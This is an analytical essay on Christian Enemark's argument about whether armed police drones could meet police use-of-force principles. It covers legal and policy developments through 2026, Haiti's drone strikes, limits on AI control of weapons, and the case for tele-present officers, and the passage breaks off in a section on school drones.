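# Christian Enemark on Armed Police Drones and the Tele-Present Officer

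## The question Enemark asks, and how near armed police drones are

An armed police drone is a small, uncrewed aircraft that an officer steers and sees through remotely. The officer can use it to fire a taser dart, a pepper ball or conceivably a bullet at a person. Police in many countries already fly drones with cameras to search for missing people, watch crowds or follow suspects. Christian Enemark, professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, has asked whether police could ever arm drones ethically.

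Enemark came to policing from the study of war. His University of Southampton page, *Professor Christian Enemark*, lists *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013) among his four books. According to a University of Southampton biography, he led DRONETHICS, a project on the ethics and governance of drone violence funded by the European Research Council, from 2018 to 2023. He makes his argument about the police in two texts from those years. *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (2021) appeared in the journal *Criminal Justice Ethics*, and he reworked it for chapter 3 of his open-access book *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023). Chapter 6 of the book extends the discussion to artificial intelligence. He does not seem to have written about police drones at any length since. A short text of May 2023, *A code of ethics for drone users*, has "police" among its catalogue keywords, but the November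 2023 article listed in his E-International Relations *Author profile* is about military users, and his current research concerns humanlike robots in war.

### What he asks, and what he leaves out

Enemark defines an armed drone as a reusable aircraft with no human on board that carries at least one weapon and the sensors and communications to direct it. A tele-present officer controls the drone remotely for the police, watching and acting at a scene through it without being in danger there. An on-scene officer is physically present and can get hurt. Many of the weapons in question are less-lethal, which means their makers did not design them to kill. These include tasers, pepper spray, tear gas and rubber bullets. They can still kill, which is a reason to avoid the word "non-lethal", although officials and legislators often use it.

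Enemark asks whether an officer who acts through an armed drone could keep to the principles that already limit police use of force. Roughly, these require police to use force only when nothing milder will do, to do no more harm than the threat warrants, and to plan operations to make force less likely. He also asks in what situations, if the officer could keep to these principles, it would be right to use the weapon to stop a suspect or protect the public.

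Enemark first sets aside some related disputes, starting with privacy. He opens with a flight over Minneapolis on 29 May 2020, four days after a police officer there killed George Floyd. US Customs and Border Protection diverted a Predator, a large military-type drone, from its patrol of the Canadian border to circle above the protests in the city for about three hours. It carried a camera but no weapon. Thirty-five members of Congress later complained that such surveillance could intimidate people and deter them from taking part in public life. Enemark takes the complaint seriously, but he thinks that others have discussed it thoroughly and that it also applies to closed-circuit television and the monitoring of bank transactions, so he focuses on the right to life instead.

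Enemark also excludes large missile-carrying drones. He thinks President Barack Obama probably had Predators and Hellfire missiles in mind when he insisted that no successor should "deploy armed drones over U.S. soil". A government that used a drone to kill a chosen person in its own country would, Enemark thinks, most likely be carrying out an extrajudicial execution. Police departments mostly buy the kind of quadcopters that hobbyists fly. The case he regards as open is therefore a small drone controlled by an officer who wants to protect people and whose intention is not, or not only, to kill. Drones that destroy themselves on impact are excluded by definition because they are not reusable.

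Narrowing the question is sensible because it avoids judging every use by the worst ones. Privacy is harder to separate from the question, because the camera drones that police buy for surveillance are the obvious ones to arm later. The biggest change since 2021 has been in how many of these drones departments can fly, and how far.

### The products and laws he found

The hardware had existed for years when Enemark wrote. He notes that Customs and Border Protection was reportedly interested as early as 2010 in weapons that would let its drones immobilise people. In 2014 the US company Chaotic Moon, which hoped to sell the technology to police, publicly demonstrated a taser-armed drone by shocking one of its interns, who had volunteered. That year the South African firm Desert Wolf began selling the Skunk Riot Control Copter, an eight-rotor drone with loudspeakers to warn people below and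 four paintball barrels that can rapidly fire plastic balls, dye markers or pepper balls. Desert Wolf offered it to mining companies for dealing with strikers. In 2015 the French manufacturer Aero Surveillance introduced a launcher that could reportedly carry up to eighteen tear gas grenades.

Police in Lucknow, in northern India, reportedly bought five Skunks that year. Their senior superintendent, Yashasvi Yadav, said the drones could "shower pepper powder on an unruly mob in case of any trouble".

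US state legislators were by then divided over arming police drones. North Dakota had become the first state to pass a law in favour of police drones with "nonlethal" weapons, while several others had banned arming any drone. In Connecticut, a 2017 bill would have exempted police "in limited circumstances" from a ban on drones with deadly weapons, but it died in committee. The stun-gun maker Taser International had sounded out potential customers about an airborne taser at a police chiefs' conference in 2016, months after Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives on a ground robot.

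These demonstrations, sales pitches, bills and one reported purchase do not amount to an established practice. In 2021 Enemark knew of no report that police anywhere had used an armed drone violently, though police have since done so over crowds. Taser's spokesman talked about terrorists behind barricades, a case in which almost anyone would want the police to have more options, but the Skunk and the Lucknow purchase were for crowds.

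The International Association of Chiefs of Police, which Enemark calls the world's peak body for police leaders, opposed arming police drones. The policy he quotes says they "shall not be equipped with weapons of any kind". The association thought public acceptance of force from the air "doubtful" and feared that arming drones would turn communities against unarmed police drones too.

Enemark thinks this position is pragmatic when it should be principled. If the objection to arming drones is that the public would dislike it, the objection weakens as the public gets used to the idea. He would prefer a policy based on the established principles for police use of force, which do not change with public opinion. He does say at the end of the article that the chiefs are right to be wary of making drones' reputation worse, and he has his own reasons for thinking that a crowd's reaction matters.

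### Where things stood by December 2026

The largest change since then has been in unarmed drones. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone takes off from a dock, often on the roof of a municipal building, when somebody calls the emergency number. It flies to the address, increasingly piloted by software, and streams video to an operator before any officer arrives. Enemark had already noticed one such programme in Chula Vista, California.

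The US could soon have hundreds of drone-as-first-responder programmes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group that campaigns on technology, obtained a federal list of agencies with the waivers these programmes need. According to EFF's *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026), more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies received one between April 2025, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sped up the process, and February 2026. The FAA granted 976 in the seven years before the change. An agency with a waiver may not have started a programme, and some of these agencies are fire services. Still, a police department that runs one has, apart from the weapon, most of what a tele-present officer would need: a desk, a video link and the habit of sending the drone first.

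Cities sometimes refuse first-responder drones. In July 2026 the Minneapolis city council rejected a free 75-day trial on a 6–6 vote after residents submitted 165 pages of written objections, as sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026) reported. The drones would have come from Skydio, a Californian manufacturer that also supplies New Orleans, where the question of weapons came up.

The New Orleans police adopted a drone manual in February 2024 that prohibited "weapons of any kind", the same words as the chiefs' policy. In late June 2026 a revised manual, dated 21 June, appeared on the department's website with an exception added to that sentence: "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police". A police captain had assured the city council in April that the drones were unarmed, and on 24 June the council voted 4 to 3 to pay for first-responder drones in the French Quarter.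 A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the new wording and began telephoning council members. The text disappeared on 30 June, and the manual dated 1 July forbids "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind". 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* described these events in July and brought them to wider notice.

The department told 404 Media that the June text was an early draft, and that it was not arming drones and would not do so. It did not explain how a draft got onto its website. The first page of the document, New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), is marked "Revised: 6/21/2026" but is not marked as a draft. This casts some doubt on the department's account but does not disprove it.

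The June text would not have permitted the Lucknow use, because another paragraph rules out using drones to deploy "any specialized weapons" against people at special events or protests. For everything else, the weapons clause specifies who decides but not what that person should weigh. It has no list of permitted weapons and no threshold of danger. Someone who shares Enemark's view of the chiefs' policy would not be surprised that ten added words turned a ban with no stated principle behind it into a permission. The timing suggests that the telephone calls brought the ban back, though nobody at the department has said so. If they did, public resistance restored the ban, as the chiefs had predicted, but it might not do so next time.

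Requiring written approval also works only if the paperwork is completed. Romero and Whittington (2026), in *Policy & Data Review of NOPD Drone Usage*, examined 1,000 flight records from January 2025 to January 2026 that the department had released to them. The supervisor's approval, which the rules required, was missing from 94.1 per cent, and the type of incident from 78.7 per cent. The two work for Eye on Surveillance and the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana, which want the programme suspended, and the department may hold forms it did not hand over. Even so, any outside check would depend on these records. In August the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on drone operations, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

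A superintendent who signed such an approval would still have faced federal rules. 404 Media reports that FAA regulations prohibit flying a drone that carries a "dangerous weapon", and Matthew Guariglia, a senior policy analyst at EFF, told the outlet that he did not see how armed police drones could possibly be legal. Whether pepper balls count as a dangerous weapon is open to some argument. Guariglia worries more that the rule will not last. He points out that drone pilots once had to keep their aircraft in sight, and that regulators are now phasing out that requirement for police or granting exemptions from it; the thousand-odd waivers are exemptions of this kind.

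State laws vary, and the most ambitious recent proposal is in Massachusetts, where the House voted 155 to 1 in May 2026 to ban weaponised robots, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. In mid-July the bill was with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, two weeks before the end of the formal session. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* classes drones as robotic devices, and chemical irritants and "kinetic impact projectiles" as weapons, so the ban would cover nearly everything in Enemark's survey. Anyone who makes, sells, owns or operates such a machine would face at least eighteen months in custody.

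The bill's exception for police covers explosives, the destruction of property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and related testing and training. An officer could blow open a door, but nothing in the exception allows an officer to fire at a person, however dangerous. Some summaries describe the exception more broadly. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an overview by the law firm Mintz, describes it as covering bomb disposal and "emergency situations involving imminent threats".

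Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Mintz, he thought it would rule out beneficial police uses and limit officers' ability to use force by robot.

Where there is no statute, much has depended on the manufacturers. Skydio wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in an interview that he had "gotten some things wrong" on the subject and that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the product. Bry had been asked about the military, but EFF applied his answer to policing, concluding that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws. In the same post, EFF mentioned a company planning school trials of drones that can crash into a gunman or spray irritants.

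EFF has opposed armed police robots since 2021. Before proposing a ban in June 2026, it had already rejected arming them with tear gas as well as bullets, whether a person or a computer controls the machine. The ban would forbid police to use drones or ground robots to inflict any bodily harm, including with tasers or pepper spray, and would stop cities and states from buying weaponised models. EFF presents this as an advance on San Francisco, which in 2022 barred its police only from using robots for deadly force. The proposed ban would apply in all cases, including those in which Enemark thinks a remote officer might do less harm than an officer on the spot.

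In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, which EFF published at the end of November, Guariglia (2026) wrote that many lawmakers and residents were realising that "there are no laws protecting them" from armed police drones and robots. That is too strong for the country as a whole. Several states had bans by the mid-2010s, and Guariglia himself had told 404 Media in July that he could not see how arming police drones would be legal. The claim is closer to the truth for a city like New Orleans, where the rule was a line in the police department's own manual and changed twice in a fortnight.

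## Why police may use less force than soldiers

On 3 January 2020 a US Reaper drone fired two missiles at a vehicle near Baghdad airport, killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people. President Donald Trump called it an action "to save American lives and deliver American justice". Saving lives from a coming attack could be war, or something like policing, but delivering justice to a man for what he has done is punishment. Enemark opens *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023) with this case because he thinks we must settle what kind of violence a killing is before we can judge it properly.

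Enemark thinks people often judge a killing first and then pick the label that suits their verdict. Critics condemn a killing by calling it an "assassination", while a government that calls it "war" claims some legitimacy for it, since wars can be just. Enemark would rather critics call an act war, if it is war, and then argue that the war is unjust. If it is not war, the state cannot use the rules of war and has to justify the killing as law enforcement, either as punishment or as policing. He classes US drone strikes on named terrorist suspects abroad as punishment without a trial, and the use of small police drones as policing.

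### One armed man under two sets of rules

Suppose a small armed drone hovers over a man walking across a yard with a rifle on his shoulder. He is not threatening anyone at the moment. If he is an enemy fighter in a war, the drone's operator may kill him without warning because of his status, even while he is eating or asleep. If a family lives next door, the operator must weigh the likely harm to them against the military benefit, but may still put them in considerable danger.

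If the operator is a police officer, only the man's behaviour can justify using force against him. Carrying the rifle may be a crime, so the police can try to arrest him, but they should plan the arrest so that nobody has to shoot. They should tell him to put the rifle down. If he aims it at a neighbour, they can use force to protect the neighbour, and lethal force if lesser force would not be enough. If he drops it and runs, they must not shoot him unless he still endangers somebody, whereas a soldier may keep firing at an enemy who retreats without surrendering.

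Enemark is not quite consistent about the risk to bystanders. He writes that police force "ought never to put the lives of innocent bystanders at risk", but he also expects police to weigh that risk and reduce it. Police could follow the second, weaker rule, but the first would forbid almost any gunshot in a street. He also softened his rule about warnings. In the 2021 article he writes that police have no moral permission to attack suspects without warning, but in the book he writes that they "generally" have none. This allows for exceptions, such as a suicide bomber in a crowd who might set off the bomb if warned.

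Police have less freedom than soldiers over whom they may harm and when, but they may use some weapons that are banned in war. The Hague Declaration of 1899 bans expanding bullets in war, but police may use them because a bullet that stops in the suspect will not hit the person behind. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for riot control, so an army could not lawfully use the tear gas launcher that Aero Surveillance offered to police in battle.

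### The police standard

Enemark begins with Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. Apart from executions after a conviction, it excuses a death only when the death results from force that was "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending someone from unlawful violence, making an arrest or preventing an escape, and quelling a riot or insurrection. These conditions give an officer little guidance on what to do.

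For more detail, Enemark turns to two UN documents for police, the 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Neither is a binding treaty, though both are influential. On his reading they are also stricter than the wording of Article 2, because an escape or a riot is not enough to justify potentially lethal force. That must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". He draws from the Basic Principles a test with five stages:

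- Legality: domestic law allows the force, and that law respects the international ban on arbitrary killing.
- Precaution: the state planned the operation to make lethal force, injury and death less likely.
- Necessity: police needed this kind and amount of force, at that time, for a legitimate purpose.
- Proportionality: the harm police expected to cause to the suspect and to bystanders was not excessive, given the threat and the purpose.
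- Accountability: if police killed or seriously injured someone, the state investigated effectively.

Enemark concentrates on precaution, necessity and proportionality. He regards legality and accountability as procedural, since legislators need a standard to write into law and investigators need one to judge an officer by. This focus is reasonable for his question, because a drone mostly changes what an officer can see and do. But procedures can fail independently of the standards they apply, as the missing approvals in the New Orleans flight records suggest.

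Enemark takes his account of necessity from Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who distinguished three senses of the word. Suppose the drone over the yard carries a taser. Force is qualitatively necessary only if no milder means would work, so the officer may not shock the man if talking would persuade him to put the rifle down. It is quantitatively necessary only up to the amount required, so if one shock makes him drop the rifle, the officer may not shock him again. And it is temporally necessary only against an immediate threat, one that leaves "seconds, not hours". If the man has said he will shoot his brother tonight, the police still have time to do something else, so force is not yet necessary.

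Proportionality can forbid force even when nothing else would work. Shooting might be the only way to stop a thief from escaping, but police may not shoot if the thief endangers nobody. The principle also protects anyone police might hit by mistake.

Precaution applies earlier, to the people who plan an operation. They should train officers in several ways of using force, have them give warnings where appropriate, and make sure medical help can arrive quickly. A bad plan can leave an officer with no good choice, and much of the fault then lies with the planners. Sending an armed drone instead of an officer is a planning decision, so it must meet the requirement of precaution before anyone fires. That includes leaving the police with a wide enough range of responses.

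### Does one morality govern all killing?

Some philosophers deny that war and policing have different moral rules. Jeff McMahan, whose view Enemark summarises, thinks that the same principles govern killing everywhere and that permission to use force depends on who is in the right. If a robber attacks a pedestrian, the pedestrian may fight back and a passing police officer may use force to help, but the robber has no permission to use force. McMahan would judge soldiers in the same way, so those who fight for an unjust cause are more like the robber than the officer.

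Enemark answers that it is much harder to tell who is in the right in war than in policing, since each side in a war insists that it alone is just. He quotes Michael Walzer's description of war as "a coercively collectivizing enterprise". War forces people into groups, and nobody can examine each member's moral standing. Enemark therefore finds it more useful to hold soldiers and police to different standards.

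This is a good practical reason for separate rules, but it does not refute McMahan, who distinguishes the underlying morality of war from the laws it is sensible to have. The dispute also matters less for police than for soldiers. McMahan's account of justified force already resembles policing, so if he is right, soldiers lose permissions to use force and police gain few, if any. A possible exception is a gang leader who has ordered murders and is now asleep. A follower of McMahan might say that the leader has forfeited protection, and that police may kill him if nothing else will prevent the next murder. Heyns's temporal test forbids this because the threat is not immediate.

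### Danger to the person who uses force

Enemark treats war as a contest, an idea he takes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who likened war to a duel. If only one side can get hurt, there is no contest. Enemark allows that some fighters may be beyond the enemy's reach, since even a bomber crew at high altitude could crash. But someone who flies a drone from another continent faces no physical danger. He counts that person's violence as war only if it relieves an immediate danger to people on the ground, such as friendly troops or local civilians, whose risk the operator shares in sympathy.

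This is sharing only in a weak sense. It also brings the operator's position close to other-defence, which permits an officer to use force to protect someone else. The remote killing that Enemark most readily calls war therefore already resembles policing.

Governments have a duty to protect the human rights of their officers, so they should train and equip them well and keep them out of unnecessary danger. An operator's safety makes it harder for Enemark to classify a drone strike as war, but policing does not have to be a contest, so he counts that safety as an advantage there. It might also make officers less inclined to use force. However, a tele-present officer can hardly claim to have fired in self-defence, so the case for firing has to rest on danger to someone else.

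### Could drones make police more like soldiers?

Enemark cites several writers who see police drones as a military technology brought into domestic use. Ian Shaw traces the drone's development from surveillance to air strikes and then to "a policing technology". Michael Salter calls the police use of drones a new stage in the militarisation of policing. Oliver Davis describes a familiar pattern in which governments test coercive technologies abroad and then give them to police forces that are becoming more paramilitary.

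Enemark thinks they are wrong about the hardware. Under the US 1033 Program, the military passes surplus equipment such as grenade launchers and mine-resistant vehicles to local police. It has not done the same with Predator drones and Hellfire missiles, and police mostly buy hobbyists' quadcopters instead.

This reply has become weaker, because armies now fight with small drones too. Enemark mentions in his book that Islamic State dropped grenades from modified commercial drones in 2016 and that Ukraine used small drones with small bombs in 2022, so a quadcopter's size and origin no longer show that it is a civilian tool.

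His other point is more convincing. Even if police use different equipment from soldiers, they could pick up military attitudes, including a military sense of when it is acceptable to hurt people. An officer who thinks of a neighbourhood as enemy territory could misuse a hobbyist's drone as easily as a military Predator.

Enemark adds that his standard assumes a liberal idea of policing, in which officers serve the public and everyone has the same human rights. In many countries the police serve a ruling elite and use force against its opponents. People there may see the police as enemies, and the moral distinction between policing and war is most likely to break down there. He connects this with non-democracies, but the attitude can appear in democracies too. The officer who looked forward to showering an "unruly mob" with pepper powder worked in India.

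### Haiti's drone attacks

Haiti has since tested the distinction between policing and war on a large scale. Since March 2025 its security forces have attacked gangs in and around Port-au-Prince with quadcopters carrying explosives, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). Vectus Global, a private military company led by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, has supported them. The task force in charge sits outside the normal oversight of the National Police, as IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* explains. Enemark's definition of an armed drone excludes these quadcopters because they blow themselves up, but that does not affect whether a killing is war or policing.

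Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes* (2026), the dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who apparently did not belong to criminal groups. If this is a war and the gang members are combatants, the main question is whether the harm to those 60 people was excessive. If it is policing, the state must also justify each of the other 1,183 or so deaths by what that person was doing at the time.

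Enemark's criteria do not settle whether the gangs' violence is warlike. He considers violence for a purely criminal purpose unwarlike, and the gangs get part of their income from kidnapping and extortion. But they also control most of the capital and have tried to influence elections. They endanger police and residents, so a strike that relieved an immediate danger could pass his test of shared risk.

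UN officials have judged the drone strikes in Haiti by human rights law, which is in effect the police standard. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that most of the strikes were "likely unlawful", according to *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Oral update*, a summary by the UN's Geneva office (UNOG). The strikes had killed at least 559 people by then. In March 2026 his office reported that some or even most of the drone and helicopter attacks could be targeted killings, because they appeared to involve "predetermined, intentional, and deliberate use of lethal force" against people identified in advance (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Haitian gangs expand reach as police are accused of ‘summary executions’*). Private military companies have the same human rights obligations as the national police, according to UNOG's *Haiti UN Human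 Rights report*.

If the UN office has described the strikes correctly, they fail Enemark's test. A planned strike against a particular person is hard to reconcile with "seconds, not hours", and is closer to what he calls punishment without trial. The UN office also found no sign that the judicial authorities had opened an investigation. Enemark sets accountability aside as procedural, but it matters a great deal here, because without an investigation it is very hard to establish what the dead were doing when the drones hit them.

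In Amnesty International's *Haiti*, Ana Piquer, the organisation's Americas director, called on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and "under what legal framework". Enemark would also want to know this first. He recognises that some drone violence is "grey", neither clearly war nor clearly law enforcement, and that a state can exploit the doubt by resolving it in its own favour.

The UN documented at least 514 deaths in operations against gangs in Haiti from July to September 2026, though not all were from drones (Xinhua, *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti*, 2026). In November, it urged the forces there to use lethal force only as a last resort (AFP, *ONU insta a las fuerzas en Haití a usar la fuerza letal*, 2026).

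### How much police could leave to AI

The stricter police standard also limits how far an officer could hand control of an armed drone to artificial intelligence. In chapter 6 of the book, Enemark starts from the principle that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control" and argues that the amount of control required depends on the situation. Under green-light control, an AI may recommend a target, but nothing fires until a human approves. Under red-light control, the AI initiates an attack, which proceeds unless a human stops it.

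Enemark considers whether the target is a person or an object, and whether the purpose is to attack, to protect the drone or to protect people. He also considers three settings, which are policing, war zones with few civilians or friendly troops, and war zones "cluttered" with them. He assumes that police drones have no inanimate targets, which leaves fifteen combinations of target, purpose and setting.

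| Target and purpose | War, few bystanders | War, many bystanders | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, to attack | Red-light | Green-light | Not considered |
| Object, to protect the drone | Red-light | Red-light, with longer to intervene | Not considered |
| Object, to protect people | Red-light | Red-light | Not considered |
| Person, to attack | Green-light | No AI help | No AI help |
| Person, to protect the drone | Green-light | Green-light | No AI help |
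| Person, to protect people | Red-light, with longer to intervene | Green-light | Green-light |

Six combinations allow red-light control, six require green-light control and three allow no AI help. Two of those three are in policing. Enemark thinks that attacking people is foreign to police work and closer to extrajudicial execution. Police also may not harm a person to save a drone, because a drone is only a machine. Both bans apply even without AI, so if protesters throw stones at a police drone and endanger nobody, the officer should fly it away or accept its loss.

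Police may have AI help only to defend people, and only under green-light control. Even then, Enemark doubts that an AI should recommend human targets to police at all. He points out that critics have found software for recognising faces and emotions inaccurate and discriminatory. People who are mentally ill, intoxicated or disabled can be especially hard to read. He also argues that officers judge other people's intentions partly from lived experience and empathy, whereas an AI has no feelings.

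The argument about accuracy depends on the technology, which has improved a great deal since 2023. Better technology does not affect the argument about empathy, but that argument needs some evidence that empathy helps officers judge strangers better under pressure.

Enemark would sometimes let an AI choose when to fire. Once a human has decided that only lethal force will stop a particular hostage-taker or suicide bomber, an AI might choose a moment that is safer for bystanders. But a hostage-taker could begin to surrender after that decision, so the officer would still need a way to call off the shot.

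The assumption that police drones have no inanimate targets now looks out of date. In December 2025 the US Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of its annual defence legislation. The Act lets state and local police with federal training disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat, for instance to a stadium crowd. Much of the equipment works from the ground, by jamming or taking over the hostile drone's radio link, but some interceptor drones are reusable and fire a net at their target. If a net launcher counts as a weapon, these interceptors fit Enemark's definition of an armed drone.

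His reasoning partly supports red-light control here. Destroying an object is less serious than harming a person, and he thinks an AI can identify an incoming missile more easily than it can judge a person's intentions. A drone carrying a bomb towards a stadium might also leave an officer only seconds to act. But a drone approaching a stadium might instead belong to a careless hobbyist, and a disabled drone could fall on the crowd. Green-light control seems the better default because police owe bystanders more care than soldiers do. Red-light control seems justified only when a drone is plainly attacking and waiting for an officer's decision would get people killed.

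## The case for the remote officer: less danger, less fear, less force

An officer a few metres from an armed suspect has to judge whether force is necessary and proportionate while wondering whether the suspect is about to shoot. Enemark argues that a tele-present officer, who does not have that worry, might judge better.

On this argument, a government owes its officers protection, so it has a reason to send a drone into danger in their place, provided the drone does the job at least as well as an officer on the spot. Enemark then considers how safety affects the decision to use force. Tele-present officers never need to defend themselves, so fear for their lives cannot lead them to fire. They can wait until they are sure that nothing milder will work, and meanwhile warn the suspect through the drone's loudspeaker. If they do, police would use force less often, and suspects and bystanders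 would be safer too.

A lot depends on the proviso in the first step, and therefore on how much an officer can see through a camera. For now, we can assume that the picture is good.

### A hand inside a jacket

Police have sometimes shot people who were reaching for a phone. Officers looking for a man with a gun might find someone in a car park who fits the description. If he suddenly puts his hand inside his jacket, an officer five metres away may have less than a second to decide whether to shoot. The officer may think a phone is more likely than a gun and still shoot, because wrongly assuming it is a phone could be fatal. The expected harm from waiting is the probability that the man is reaching for a gun multiplied by the harm he would do with it, and the officer is the most likely victim.

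If the officer is instead operating a drone over the car park, and nobody else is in range, the police could lose the drone by waiting if the object is a gun, but they must not hurt a person to save it. Even a high probability of a gun would not justify firing yet. The officer can tell the man to take his hand out slowly, then see what he is holding.

This advantage shrinks when somebody else is nearby. If a woman is loading shopping into the next car, the tele-present officer may have to act quickly to protect her, and Enemark accepts that defending others can create this pressure. Police colleagues on the ground also reduce the advantage, because they would have the same fears as before and weapons of their own, and the tele-present officer might fire to protect them. The argument is therefore strongest when police can keep everyone else out of range.

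The argument also applies only when danger to the officer helps explain the shooting. *For When the Sky Is Not the Limit* (Spallanzani 2017), a law-review note on whether officers would shoot less through a drone, describes several police killings. In 2014 Officer Timothy Loehmann killed Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old who had pulled a pellet gun from his waistband, because Loehmann thought the gun was real. A remote officer might have waited to see what the boy did with it. In 2015 Officer Michael Slager fired eight rounds at Walter Scott, who was running away, and it is much less clear that a safer officer would have behaved differently.

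### Shields, overalls and stress

Enemark cites the UN's Basic Principles, which recommend that police have shields, helmets, bullet-proof vests and bullet-proof vehicles "in order to decrease the need to use weapons of any kind". He suggests that sending a drone in an officer's place could be a similar precaution.

The comparison with a shield works better for an unarmed drone, because a camera also protects an officer without adding a new way to hurt anyone. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* makes a similar claim for police camera drones, arguing that an early look at a dangerous place gives officers more time to choose a course of action and makes a violent confrontation less likely. If that is right, police could get much of the benefit without arming the drone. The case for a weapon has to rest on situations in which watching and talking are not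 enough.

Enemark's one real-world example is Northern Ireland, where he writes that police achieved "a drastic reduction in the use of force" after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. His source is *Protecting the right to life in the context of policing assemblies*, a 2011 UN Human Rights Council report by Christof Heyns, whose account of necessity Enemark also uses. Heyns mentions the reduction in one sentence, as a comment by an interviewee "with practical experience in Northern Ireland". He does not name the interviewee or give any figures or dates.

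Other people Heyns interviewed also said that police without protective gear resort more readily to firearms. A former policeman made the slightly different point that officers who carry only live rounds will sooner or later fire them at a hostile crowd. These informed opinions make the idea plausible, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

Some evidence suggests that police in Northern Ireland became more restrained, but none shows that shields were the reason. Rights and Security International, which opposes plastic bullets, says in its *2005 Report on Plastic Bullets* that neither the police nor the army fired one there between September 2002 and July 2005. It also quotes the chief constable telling the Policing Board in December 2004 that the police intended not to use them. By then the region had a peace agreement and a reformed police service, so a change of equipment is only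 one of several possible explanations. Enemark says the example "demonstrated" mutual risk reduction, which is too strong a claim to base on one interviewee's remark.

He also cites Kyle Stelmack, who argued in a 2015 law-journal article that a remote officer avoids the stress and anxiety that often lead to force, especially excessive force. This prediction assumes that most of the stress comes from physical danger. An officer watching through a drone as a man threatens a child would be safe but still under great stress. Enemark cites the same article for the opposing worry that a remote officer may misread a suspect's demeanour.

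Some supporters expect drones with non-deadly weapons to end the need for American police to militarise further and to dramatically reduce the number of people they kill, which is almost a thousand a year. They argue that police adopted military training, tactics and equipment because the "wars" on drugs and terror made their work more dangerous, and that militarisation damaged their relations with the public. Drones, they say, would keep officers out of danger and so remove the legal justification for deadly force.

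But this claim is too strong, because police may also use deadly force to protect others, and that justification still applies when the officer is safe. Many encounters also become dangerous only once an officer is already there, for instance at a traffic stop, when it is too late to send a drone instead. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that police could bring fewer armoured vehicles and rifles to a siege if a drone went in first.

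### A sniper in a tower and a bomb in Dallas

Enemark finds an armed drone easiest to justify against a lone sniper firing from a tall building into a crowd. The threat to life is severe and continuing, so police have no time for slower methods. Anyone climbing the stairs to stop the sniper would also be in danger. If no bystanders are near the sniper, a shot from the drone is unlikely to hit the wrong person. He concludes that using the drone would "likely be both necessary and proportionate".

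In this example, the danger to the crowd justifies the shot, and the drone helps because it can reach the sniper quickly. The officer's own safety adds little to the justification. Police would still have to choose a less harmful weapon if one would stop the shooting fast enough.

Enemark also sees a possible advantage in the angle of fire. A bullet from an officer on the street travels roughly level and may pass through a suspect and hit somebody behind, while a bullet from directly overhead would go into the ground. It could still ricochet, he points out, if the suspect were standing on a hard surface, and most people in a city are. The drone would also have to hold steady enough to aim. Overhead fire might help in a park, but it is not a general reason to prefer drones.

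The closest real case involved a ground robot. In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five Dallas police officers, then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying C-4 and detonated the explosive beside him. Enemark calls this use of a robot unprecedented but does not judge whether it was right.

Johnson was clearly dangerous. He had told negotiators he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. David Brown, the police chief, said other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. If Johnson had still been shooting into the street, the case would have resembled that of the sniper in the tower.

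By the time police killed him, though, he was cornered and held no hostages. The greatest danger was to any officers sent in to get him, and it was immediate only if police had to send them. If police could contain him, they had hours rather than seconds, and the killing did not meet Heyns's temporal test for necessity. The best reply is that they could not be sure of containing him, or that he might have set off a bomb elsewhere. Brown had to decide under that uncertainty, so his decision is understandable, but the case for necessity looks weak.

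Dallas is also a difficult case for the argument that officers use less force when they are safe. The robot put no officer at risk, yet police used it to kill. This was partly because it carried an explosive charge, which could not be used with less force. A robot with tear gas or a taser might have given them a less lethal option to try first.

### Drones in school corridors

Schools in three US states are preparing to use armed drones against people with guns. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* that at least nine schools were due to have them in the 2026–27 school year, three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The supplier is a start-up in Austin, Texas, which most reports call Campus Guardian Angel and Reynolds calls Mithril Defense. LaGrone (2026) reported in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school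 with drones on campus* that Florida was the first state to fund and test such a programme inside school buildings. The first installation was at Deltona High School, which has about 1,700 students.

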